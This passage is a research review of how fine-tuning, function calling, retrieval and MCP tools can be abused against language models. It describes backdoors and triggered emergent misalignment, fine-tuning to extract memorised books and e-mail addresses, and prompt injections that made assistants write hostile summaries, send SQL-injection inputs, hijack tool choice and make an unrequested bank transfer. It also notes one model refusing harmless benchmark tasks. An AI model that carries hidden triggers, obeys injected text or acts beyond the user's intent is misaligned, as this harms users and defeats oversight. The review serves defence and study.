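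Larger models may be easier to poison. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported that 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many misclassifications in a model with 3 billion weights as in one with 770 million. Bowen and colleagues found the same trend across 24 open models from eight families. However, Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, and the team's evidence on backdoors was inconclusive.

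Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues saw when they continued pretraining a backdoored model. In a fine-tuning service, the customer's file is usually the last data the model is trained on, so a backdoor planted through that file won't be weakened unless the provider or the developer trains the model again.

### Emergent misalignment

In the attacks above, the model learns roughly what its examples show. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on subjects absent from the training file. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers included no warning. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model praised Nazis, lied about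 facts and gave dangerous medical advice when given prompts unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

Unlike a loss of refusals, a planted behaviour can appear without a harmful request. A user may ask an innocent question, such as what to do when bored, and the model gives a malicious answer.

In control experiments, a model fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests didn't become broadly misaligned. Neither did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Since the insecure answers were identical, the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues proposed that the effect depends on whether the examples imply bad intent, as they do when an assistant gives vulnerable code to an unsuspecting user.

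They also made a version with a trigger, in which the insecure code appears only when a particular string is present. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used this dataset to test a detector of harmful fine-tuning, partly because the resulting model passes general safety benchmarks but misbehaves reliably once the tester adds the trigger. An attacker could thus combine the two effects to make a model whose broadly malicious behaviour stays hidden until a prompt includes a single phrase.

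### Personas as an explanation

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that training data other than insecure code has the same effect. They generated wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned a separate model on each set. All of these models became more misaligned than the one trained on insecure code. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, which is further evidence that the effect isn't just lost refusals.

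They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's internal activations as a sum of a few recognizable features. For an activation vector a, it finds

a ≈ Σ_i f_i d_i,

where each d_i is a fixed direction, f_i is the strength of that feature, and most of the f_i are zero. Out of 2.1 million features, the researchers took the 1,000 that had grown most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They added multiples of each direction to the model's activations and watched what changed. Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was one they named "toxic persona", which is most active on text spoken by morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

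A simple mixture captures the idea. Suppose the model's answers are a blend of the characters c it met in pretraining:

p(y | x) = Σ_c w_c p_c(y | x).

Fine-tuning on bad answers lowers the loss by raising w_c for the characters most likely to give them, and those characters also behave badly on other subjects. The mixture also explains the educational control, because a decent character would write insecure code if a teacher asked for it, so fitting those examples doesn't require shifting weight toward a malicious one. The formula only illustrates what Wang and colleagues propose, and a real network doesn't store a neat list of characters.

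Later work supports the account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. This is good evidence that such features can cause misalignment, but weaker evidence that they are the whole cause, since the steering experiments add a direction by hand and fine-tuning changes much else.

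### How strong is the effect?

The rates vary so much that some researchers doubt the phenomenon is robust. Most studies have a language model score each answer for alignment and coherence, and count the answers that score below a threshold for alignment and above one for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that results depend on the judge and the thresholds, and that real misalignment can be hard to distinguish from a general drop in quality caused by fine-tuning.

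The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the questions. The best-known figure for GPT-4o, about 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues picked these eight afterwards because they showed interesting behavior. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

In a large replication, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models separately on secure and insecure code. They counted only the difference between the two, which removes the general damage that any fine-tuning can do. GPT-4o showed the effect clearly. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both runs. Three others showed it in one run, and the remaining seven showed it in neither. Smaller studies also report low rates for insecure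 code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists six runs with rates between 1.75% and 5.25%, and in four of them the error range extends to zero.

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. The open models that became misaligned had first learned an average of 93% of the coding task, so a developer acting in good faith could stop early and lose little. This doesn't protect an application's users from a malicious developer, who can keep training.

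*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a more skeptical account. Its experiments produced misalignment, but a few good examples seemed to erase it almost at once. After the researchers normalized the data while keeping its meaning, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The researchers suspect that part of the effect comes from surface properties of the datasets and from the methods used to test for it.

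The skeptics make a good case that insecure code is a weak and unreliable cause of emergent misalignment in most open models. They have not explained the results from GPT-4o, where separate teams found the effect, or from the bad-advice datasets, which produce more of it. The increase in the effect with model size is worrying for commercial APIs, because the models that providers sell for fine-tuning tend to be large.

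### Misalignment that depends on context

Wang and colleagues also measured how much bad data it takes to cause emergent misalignment. They kept the file at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. Fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code brought it back to nearly normal. These figures suggest that accidental emergent misalignment would be rare, because few developers would overlook a file in which a quarter of the answers were wrong.

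Dubiński and colleagues showed that such tests can be misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training file. The researchers then added a system prompt that asked for answers in a code-like format, which made the questions look more like the training data. With 20% insecure code in the file, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

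In the mixture, the weights depend on the prompt x, so w_c becomes w_c(x). A model trained on both good and bad data can keep its malicious character for prompts that resemble the bad examples and behave well on all others. This is a backdoor, though nobody planted it or chose its trigger. It is a likely outcome because most real training files mix good data with bad.

Training the model again on good data helps but doesn't remove the problem completely. After 10,000 further examples of helpful and harmless conversation, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the code-like system prompt, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, while untuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

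The educational control also caused more misalignment than it had first appeared to. When Dubiński and colleagues framed the test questions as material for a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on that dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never under the usual prompts. The rate for GPT-4o models was only 0.3%. Giving a legitimate reason for the insecure code therefore prevented misalignment much better in GPT-4o than in GPT-4.1, a difference that testing only the older model would have missed.

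## Fine-tuning that brings out memorised text and personal data

Fine-tuning can also expose parts of a model's original training data. Models learn some of this data well enough to repeat it exactly, including passages from copyrighted books and people's contact details. Providers train their models not to repeat this material, but a customer's fine-tuning job can undo that training, much as it undoes refusals.

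### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized a text if its weights store the text in some form. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes this from extraction, which happens when the model reproduces the text in its output. A model may have memorized text that nobody manages to extract. Researchers can't look up a passage in the weights, so they infer memorization from extraction.

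That inference only works if the match is too long to be a coincidence. The probability that a model writes a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Suppose a model has never seen the passage but predicts English well enough to get each next word right half the time. It has a 1 in 32 chance of matching five words in a row and a 1 in 137 billion chance of matching 37. Cooper gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the standard minimum for claiming extraction.

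Safety training leaves harmful knowledge in a model's weights because it mainly makes the opening words of a harmful answer unlikely and has little effect on the later ones. Training a model not to recite a passage probably leaves the passage in the weights for the same reason.

### E-mail addresses

Pelrine and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could get GPT-4 to give out private e-mail addresses, which it normally refused to do. They fine-tuned it on ten questions about real people's addresses, each with the correct answer, and ten about invented people, where the answer was that the model didn't know the person. OpenAI's dataset screening accepted the training file.

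The researchers then asked the model for the addresses of 20 other prominent people, most of them in AI. They asked five times for each person and counted a success if at least one answer was right. The model got 10 of the 20, but only two of those were hard to guess. The other eight were simple combinations of the person's name and a domain, so a model could have produced them from the person's name and workplace without having seen the address.

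The experiment shows clearly that fine-tuning on a small file can stop GPT-4 from refusing to give out addresses. The evidence that it recalled the addresses is much weaker, since it rests on two people. Allowing five attempts also makes the attack look more useful than it was, because someone who didn't already know the address might have had to choose among five different answers. Everyone tested was well known, so their addresses may appear on many web pages, and the result is weak evidence about a private person whose address appears on only one.

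Ten examples were also enough in earlier work cited by Pelrine and colleagues. In *The Janus Interface* (2023), Chen, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and the much older GPT-2 to reveal e-mail addresses. OpenAI's screening rejected two of Chen's datasets when Pelrine's team submitted them to fine-tune GPT-4.

### From addresses to passages

A long passage is better evidence of memorization than an address because it is much harder to guess. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), Nasr, Rando and colleagues extracted such passages by fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's public API. They did this to weaken its chatbot training so that it would go back to continuing text. Cooper, a co-author, says the fine-tuned model produced pieces of *New York Times* articles. The researchers counted only matches of at least 50 tokens.

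Earlier researchers had prompted the model with random text or with the exact opening of a passage. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether a description of a passage would be enough to make a model reproduce it. They fine-tuned models to expand plot summaries into full prose, a task a company might reasonably want a writing assistant to do.

To make the training data, the researchers cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt in about half as many words. Each training example gave the model a summary, the author's name and a target length, with the original excerpt as the desired answer. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through their APIs, and DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public, through a hosted training service.

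The tests covered 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. For 30 of them, the model had been fine-tuned on other books by the same author, and for the other 51, only on novels by Haruki Murakami. No model's fine-tuning file contained the book it was tested on. The researchers gave the model a summary of each excerpt in the test book and collected 100 answers to each summary.

### How the coverage measure works

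Liu and colleagues call their main measure book memorization coverage. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compare every answer with the whole test book, and find each run of at least five consecutive words that appears in both.
2. Remove any five-word stretch that also appears in the prompt, and discard what is left of a run if it is shorter than five words.
3. Mark the surviving words as covered wherever they occur in the book.
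4. Pool the marks from all the answers, and divide the number of covered words by the number of words in the book.

If N is the number of words in book B, and M(g, B) is the set of word positions that survive the first three steps for answer g, then

coverage = |⋃_g M(g, B)| / N.

A word counts as covered even if only one answer out of thousands matched it.

Untuned GPT-4o scored 7.36% on average over the 81 books, and its longest match was 26 words. The fine-tuned models averaged 35.24% when they had trained on the same author and 48.54% when they had trained only on Murakami. The Murakami-trained models likely scored higher because they were tested on a different set of books, which includes popular titles such as *Twilight*, *The Da Vinci Code* and *A Game of Thrones*. Coverage rose with a book's popularity, and its rank correlation with the number of Goodreads ratings was 0.704.

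Some of the results leave little doubt about memorization. GPT-4o's coverage of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* rose from 7.9% to 91.9%, and 68.9% of the book's words were in matching spans of 50 words or more. The longest single match in the study was more than 460 words long.

Liu and colleagues tested the same books on Llama-3.1-405B before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, since Meta released both versions. The base model reached 92.0% coverage, with a longest span of 2,680 words. In the assistant version, coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning that version on Murakami's novels raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Those novels don't contain the other authors' books, so the assistant training must have left much of the text in the weights.

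### Why would Murakami unlock other authors?

The result does not depend on training on Murakami. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors and got very similar results. They also trained models on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, and on synthetic stories, then tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Woolf's novels worked about as well as Murakami's, but the synthetic stories worked much less well. The table combines results from Liu and colleagues with Cooper's figures for the synthetic stories.

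| Model | Coverage after synthetic stories | Coverage after Murakami | Matches over 20 words after synthetic stories | Matches over 20 words after Murakami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 72.3% | 0 | 551 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 70.8% | 26 | 589 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.3% | 50.6% | 11 | 142 |

The task was the same in both cases, so learning to expand summaries can't by itself explain the long matches. Liu and colleagues think the results differed because the models' original training almost certainly included Woolf's novels and did not include the synthetic stories. On this view, fine-tuning a model on text it learned in its original training makes it more likely to reproduce other text from that training.

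That is plausible, but the control doesn't rule out other explanations. Woolf and Murakami also wrote literary prose, while machine-written stories may be simpler or more uniform. Cooper suggests that training on real novels could make a model better at turning a detailed summary into the sort of wording they use. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune the model on literary novels published after its original training, which it would not have seen before.

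The models also recited passages they hadn't been asked for. Among GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words, 39.9% came from a different excerpt than the one in the prompt, compared with 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. These excerpts tended to resemble the requested one in meaning. In Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different prompts produced the same excerpt. Matches from other excerpts are some of the paper's best evidence for recall, because a summary of one scene is unlikely to supply more than 20 consecutive words of another.

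### What the coverage figure hides

Most of the words behind the 48.54% coverage figure lie in very short matches, so the figure does not show that the model could recite half the book. The next table assigns each covered word to the longest match that contains it.

| Length of match | Share of covered words, trained on Murakami | Share of covered words, trained on the same author |
|---|---|---|
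| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

In the Murakami experiment, roughly 2.7% of a typical book (48.54% × 5.6%) lay in matches of 50 words or more. In the same-author experiment, the figure was about 0.6%.

Ranking books by coverage can even put one that a model can't recite at length above one that it can. GPT-4o covered 43.0% of Ali Hazelwood's *The Love Hypothesis*, but no answer matched more than 17 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to reproduce. The model covered only 28.4% of Joan Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*, yet it produced 60 separate matches of more than 20 words, the longest 169 words.

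### Cooper's critique

Cooper published the critique partly because people considering copyright lawsuits had been asking about the paper. Cooper accepts that the long matches are real extraction and that fine-tuning can bring out memorized text, and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of such text in leading models. But Cooper rejects the coverage measure, and with it the claim that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

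The first objection is that a five-word match is too short. The pipeline generates about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so common phrases will eventually match, and one match marks every place where the phrase occurs. The software also splits words at punctuation, counting "don't" as two, so a five-word match can contain fewer than five ordinary words. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no answer matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words.

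The second objection is that the prompts themselves may produce some of the overlap. Each summary gives the model the characters, the events, their order and some of the author's distinctive words. A good writer who knows that two named friends walk to a marsh one night may well describe the scene in words that overlap with the book. The measure removes phrases copied whole from the prompt, but it can't detect phrases that a model has rebuilt from words scattered through the summary. For GPT-4o, the released code also contains an instruction to use every sentence of the summary in order, which would make such overlaps more likely.

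The same doubt applies to the eight guessable e-mail addresses. A model can produce a short string correctly because it memorised the string or because it assembled it from parts, and a count of correct answers doesn't distinguish the two.

Cooper argues that the right check would be to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' original training. The models can't have memorized those books, so any coverage would show how much of the measure is noise. The synthetic stories don't provide this check because they change the fine-tuning data but keep the same test book.

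An apparent revision of the paper addresses some of these objections. It includes the breakdown by match length that Cooper had criticized the paper for omitting. It also compares answers written for one book with an unrelated book, and finds an average coverage of 11.10%. That is more than untuned GPT-4o scored on the books it was asked about, so about 11 points of any score can come from ordinary English. The noise is probably higher, because this comparison leaves out any help that a summary of the right book would give.

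Liu and colleagues also checked whether each summary's overlap with its excerpt correlated with the longest match the models produced. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, every correlation was within 0.09 of zero. This is evidence against the idea that the summaries supplied the long matches, though Cooper doesn't claim they did. It is weaker evidence about the short matches, because a few matches of several hundred words can dominate such a correlation, and the check uses one match per excerpt while coverage adds up many.

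Cooper is right that without a test on unseen books, nobody can say how much of a 40% headline score is memorization, especially when the book has no long matches. The security finding doesn't depend on that score. GPT-4o produced no matches over 20 words from *The Handmaid's Tale* when fine-tuned on synthetic stories, but 551 when fine-tuned on Murakami. Coincidence and leaked phrases can't explain a difference of that size.

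### Could the output replace the book?

Both papers accept that a model can contain copies of works it has memorized, though Cooper adds that it is unclear how much this will matter to courts. The papers disagree about whether the extracted text could take sales from the original, which affects whether US law treats the training as fair use. Liu and colleagues argue that users could extract large parts of a book "with little effort" and that the extracted text could substitute for the book.

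Cooper replies that a covered book is a set of fragments, scattered through other text and possibly out of order. A person would need the book itself to pick out the fragments, arrange them, and write the summaries for the prompts. This describes the average book in the study well but fits *Coraline* less well, since most of that book was extracted in long stretches. The objection about the summaries still applies to *Coraline*.

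Cost is a further obstacle. Cooper estimates generating the GPT-4o answers for all 81 books cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book, far more than the price of a copy. Most of that paid for sampling 100 answers per excerpt to measure coverage. One answer per excerpt would cost about $1.40 a book, on top of roughly $300 for the fine-tuning, but it would recover less text.

Fine-tuning can leave protections outside the weights in place. Gemini often returned an empty reply with a notice that it had stopped because of recitation, and Liu and colleagues attribute some of its lower scores to this output filter. After the same training on Murakami, GPT-4o produced 716 matches of more than 20 words from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, compared with Gemini's 69.

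Accidental copying may be a more realistic problem than someone extracting a novel to avoid buying it. Liu and colleagues point out that people who fine-tune a model to write in an author's style could publish that author's sentences without knowing it. This could happen even without a summary of the original book, because the models sometimes recited a passage when the prompt merely resembled it.

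## Function calling and document retrieval

Function calling connects a model to software that acts on its output, and document retrieval connects it to documents that outsiders may have written. Unlike fine-tuning, neither changes the model's weights. An attacker can use these connections to place orders, move money or mislead a user, and may not need the model to write anything its safety training taught it to refuse.

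### A function call, step by step

Pelrine and colleagues tested function calling on their fictional food delivery assistant, which they built on GPT-4 with OpenAI's since-closed Assistants API. Its functions could fetch the menu, order a dish and check whether a customer was due a refund. When a customer asks for two pizzas, a system like this goes through four steps:

1. The developer's software sends the model one long sequence of tokens, which contains the company's instructions, the schema of every function and the customer's message. The schema for ordering lists two arguments, a dish name that should be text and a quantity that should be a number.
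2. The model continues the sequence. Instead of a reply to the customer, it outputs the name of the ordering function and a value for each argument.
3. The software reads the name and the arguments and runs the function. The model can't touch the company's database, but the software can, with whatever permissions the developer gave it.
4. The software adds the function's result to the sequence, and the model either replies to the customer or calls another function.

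Step 1 combines trusted and untrusted text by joining the company's instructions and the customer's words in a single sequence. Markers show who wrote which part, but the model's tendency to follow them comes only from training, much like its tendency to refuse some requests. In step 3, text from the customer becomes input to a program running with the company's permissions. Step 4 can also bring in text from a third party if the function returns a web page or an e-mail.

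### What a customer could get the assistant to do

The researchers posed as a customer using an ordinary chat window. They asked the assistant for the full schema of its functions, and it gave them each function's name, description and arguments. A schema isn't usually secret, but an attacker who has it doesn't have to guess what to target.

They then told the assistant to order a dish with a nonsense name and to give a string of letters as the quantity, although the schema required a number. The assistant passed both values to the function, the function reported success, and the assistant told the customer that the order had gone through. A schema is text in the model's context, so it makes a well-formed call likely but doesn't validate the call.

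The assistant also helped to attack its own functions. A researcher posed as a security tester and asked for ten inputs that might break the ordering function through SQL injection. The assistant wrote them, with a warning, but declined to send them to the function. When the researcher claimed that this was a test system with harmless data, the assistant began calling the function with those inputs. It could not check the claim, and a real attacker could say the same thing.

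These are case studies of single conversations, so they give no success rates. The made-up functions also returned a success message whatever the input. Still, the experiments show that the model won't reliably reject bad calls. Pelrine and colleagues conclude that developers should treat any function the model can call with the same caution as a public API.

The checks therefore belong in step 3, where ordinary code can enforce them. The software can verify that the quantity is a whole number in a sensible range and that the dish is on the menu. It can send the dish name to the database separately from the command, so that the database never interprets the name as code. It should also take the customer's identity from the login, not from the model's arguments. Otherwise, a customer could ask about someone else's refund by supplying another order number. Because these measures don't depend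 on how the customer words the request, they are more reliable than instructing the model to be careful.

### How retrieval brings in other people's text

A developer can't always fit a long file into the model's context, so retrieval sends only the relevant parts. The software splits the file into pieces, and an embedding model turns each piece c into a list of numbers, e(c), which the software stores. (What those lists reveal to someone who steals them is a separate problem.) When a question q arrives, the software computes e(q) and looks for the pieces whose lists are most similar. A common measure of similarity is

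sim(q, c) = e(q) · e(c) / (‖e(q)‖ ‖e(c)‖),

which is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The software then inserts the best few pieces into the model's context, and the model answers with those pieces in front of it.

The search ranks pieces of text by how closely they resemble the question, regardless of who wrote them or whether they state facts or give orders. Retrieved text from a stranger therefore enters the same sequence as the developer's instructions, which makes indirect prompt injection possible.

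Pelrine and colleagues took the Wikipedia article on Hillary Clinton, added a line addressed to the AI assistant, uploaded the file and asked for a summary. One line made the assistant reply with a single silly word instead of a summary. Another made it write a hostile summary of the neutral article, including a claim not found in the article that her religious views had met with skepticism. A third made it write a summary that reported the opposite of the facts and denied that she had ever been secretary of state.

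The hostile summary is the most worrying of the three, because a user who hasn't read the article has no reason to doubt it. The reversed summary was easier to catch, because when the researchers then asked about Clinton's religion, the assistant answered correctly from its general knowledge and contradicted what it had written.

The researchers put the planted line after section headings, between random paragraphs and at the end of shortened versions of the article. It worked in all of these positions, as long as retrieval picked up the piece that contained it. If the user asked about a section without the line, the search didn't return the line and the attack failed. An attacker who can edit only part of a document thus has some reason to put the line near the content users are likely to ask about.

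A developer can also distort retrieved facts by writing biased instructions for the assistant. In one test, the assistant told a user worried about climate change that Clinton's opposition to an oil pipeline counted against her environmental record. It told a user who called climate change a hoax that the same fact proved she sided with environmentalists. Defenses against injected text can't prevent this, because the bias comes from the developer, whom the system is built to trust.

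### From a wrong summary to a bank transfer

Injected text can also trigger function calls. Pelrine and colleagues set up an assistant to summarize text and gave it a function for transferring money to any account. They uploaded a file that asked for a large transfer and described the money as play money in a game. When the user asked only for a summary, the assistant called the transfer function.

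The assistant no longer made the transfer when its instructions warned that the function moved real money and that any use must match the user's intentions, not a third party's. A warning in the function's description wasn't enough, which the researchers took as a sign that GPT-4 gave more weight to the assistant's instructions than to function descriptions. They expected a more sophisticated injection to get past the warning in the instructions, so that warning makes an attack harder but doesn't rule one out.

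Two easier remedies don't depend on the model's judgment. The assistant's job was to summarize text, so the developer could prevent the attack by removing the function that moves money. If an assistant does need to make payments, the software can hold each one until the user approves it, showing the amount and recipient from the function call itself rather than from the model's description of it. A user who had asked for a summary would have been surprised to see a payment request. Confirmation works best when it is rare, because people who have to approve every small step will probably stop reading what they approve.

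### Tool results had no special authority

If GPT-4 followed instructions in a file, it may have given more weight to files and functions than to users, and an attacker could use them as a jailbreak. Pelrine and colleagues tried three such jailbreaks, and all of them failed. First, they added a function that labeled every request safe. The assistant called it and acknowledged the result, but still refused to write an advertisement for an illegal gambling app. Next, they had a function return harmful requests for the assistant to carry out, and it refused them as it would have in a normal chat. Finally, they gave the food delivery assistant a company policy file requiring it to answer every question, however unethical, and it still refused to write a phishing e-mail.

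Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain kinds of content, such as instructions for a phishing scam, that are objectionable whoever asks for them. Refusals offer little protection against an unauthorized bank transfer, because nothing in the request itself looks wrong. The tests covered a handful of conversations with one model, and the researchers recommended repeating them on later models, since training a model to use tools could teach it to trust those tools too much.

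### Tools from strangers

In the food delivery example, the company wrote the functions and their descriptions, so that part of the context was trustworthy. Many assistants now get their functions from outside parties through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic for connecting models to tools and databases. An MCP server publishes the name, description and arguments of each of its tools, and the model uses the descriptions to select which tool to call. Whoever runs the server can therefore write directly into the model's context.

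An attacker can put plain instructions in a tool's description. *Breaking MCP with Function Hijacking Attacks* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, in which such instructions could direct a model to fetch the user's private keys. The paper's own attack interferes earlier, when the model chooses a function. The attacker controls the description of a single function and, without seeing the user's request, tries to make the model call that function whatever the user wanted. In one demonstration on a server for the chat service Slack, the request called for a list of channels, and the attack targeted the function that posts a message.

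The attack adds a short string of tokens, δ, to the description of the target function f*. If F_δ is the list of functions with the altered description and q_1, …, q_k are sample requests, the attacker looks for the string that minimizes

L(δ) = − Σ_j log p(f* | F_δ, q_j).

The loss is the same kind as in fine-tuning, but the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Belkhiter and colleagues compute it only on the function's name, because a model that has begun to call a function usually fills in sensible arguments by itself. In most experiments, the string was 60 tokens long, about 5% of the input.

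The experiment tested five open models on 200 requests, each with two to four functions to choose from, with a separate attack string made for each request. The table shows how often each model chose the right function without an attack and how often it called the attacker's function under attack.

| Model | Right function, no attack | Attacker's function called | Called with valid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
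| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 97% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 70% | 65% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 82% | 73% |

An attacker who can't see the user's request needs one string that works for many requests. The researchers optimized strings on batches of requests that differed in their details, then tested them on reworded requests that covered the same topics but weren't used in the optimization. The strings succeeded 81.9% of the time on Mistral-7B, 72.7% on Qwen3-1.7B and 62.5% on Qwen3-8B. They mostly failed on other kinds of requests unless the attacker had included several kinds in the batch.

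The high success rates are weak evidence about commercial models, because the optimization needs white-box access and every model in the study is small. Belkhiter and colleagues didn't try the attack on a closed model. An attacker targeting GPT or Claude would have to optimize strings on an open model and transfer them, and success fell to between 11% and 28% when the researchers transferred strings between open models. Real servers may also offer far more than four functions. In a test on one example, a string optimized for a single list worked with up to about three extra functions, while one optimized for lists of several lengths worked more than 85% of the time with 25 extra.

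A simpler baseline may matter more for closed models because it needs no gradients. A larger model reads the user's request and invents a new function with an appealing description. On the reworded requests, this method beat the optimized strings in four of five comparisons. It assumes that the attacker knows roughly what the user will ask, which is reasonable for an assistant with a narrow purpose.

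A developer can treat a tool description like any other outside code by reading it before connecting the server, keeping a fixed copy, and rereading it when it changes. A reviewer has a fair chance of noticing an optimized string because it usually looks like gibberish, but an appealing description of a useless function is harder to object to. Limiting permissions helps against both, because hijacking can only trigger functions the assistant was already allowed to call.

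### How often injections work in 2026

GPT-4 readily followed planted instructions in 2023, and developers have since trained their models to resist them. How well that has worked depends heavily on the test. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an assistant uses banking, travel, office and Slack tools, and some of the tools' results contain injected instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for teams of cooperating assistants and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) used 60 business and finance tasks from another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Agent, and 232 software bugs with an injected instruction in each bug report. The models in the table had no defense besides their own training.

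| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AgentDojo, adapted | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | AgentDojo, adapted | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | AgentDojo, adapted | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AgentDojo, adapted | 24.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo, adapted | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Business and finance tasks | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Business and finance tasks | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Bug reports | 97.0% |

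The newest models do much better on AgentDojo than GPT-4.1. Flash Lite's low attack success rate probably reflects limited ability rather than good judgment, since it completed only 27.8% of the tasks without an attack, and a model that can't finish the user's task may also fail at the attacker's. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in this benchmark, which may also have lowered its rate.

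GPT-5.2 followed one injection in ten in one test and nearly all of them in another. The likely reason is that a coding assistant is supposed to act on a bug report, so a request in the report to create or delete a file looks like part of the job, and the model has little evidence that it is an attack. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections, supports this explanation. In its banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action most open, and 13.9% when the user specified everything.

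Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero on AgentDojo as immunity, and cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every frontier model they tried. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and public, whereas a real attacker can keep trying new ones.

Filters that look for injections in incoming text have the same weakness, and they can also keep the assistant from completing ordinary tasks. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the PIGuard filter cut the success rate of fixed attacks from under 10% to zero, but the attacks that *AutoDojo* generated still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had without a filter. With PIGuard, the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

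### Separating data from decisions

Databases can reliably prevent SQL injection because they can receive commands and data separately. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, builds a similar separation outside the language model. It extends the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to divide an assistant into a privileged model that never sees untrusted text and a quarantined model that can't use tools.

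Let T be the trusted text, U the untrusted text and H_t everything the assistant has done up to step t. An ordinary assistant chooses each action from all of it:

A_t = π(T, U, H_t).

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a whole program from the trusted text before anyone opens the untrusted text:

P = π(T).

Suppose a user asks the system to e-mail a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. The program finds the notes, passes them to the quarantined model to summarize and e-mails the summary. An instruction hidden in the notes may corrupt the summary, but it can't add a second e-mail, because the program is already complete and the privileged model never reads the notes.

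The attacker could still do damage through the data. For example, if the program looks up the colleague's address in the notes, whoever wrote the notes can change the address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where every value came from. Before each function call, the interpreter checks the values against the developer's rules, which might forbid sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted file.

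CaMeL would have prevented the bank transfer, because a program written to summarize a file has no reason to include a payment. It would not have prevented the hostile summary of the Clinton article, because the quarantined model still reads the planted line and writes the summary. It is also not built to stop function hijacking. In the formal account by Peters-Gill and colleagues, tool descriptions count as trusted text, so the privileged model reads them even if an attacker wrote them.

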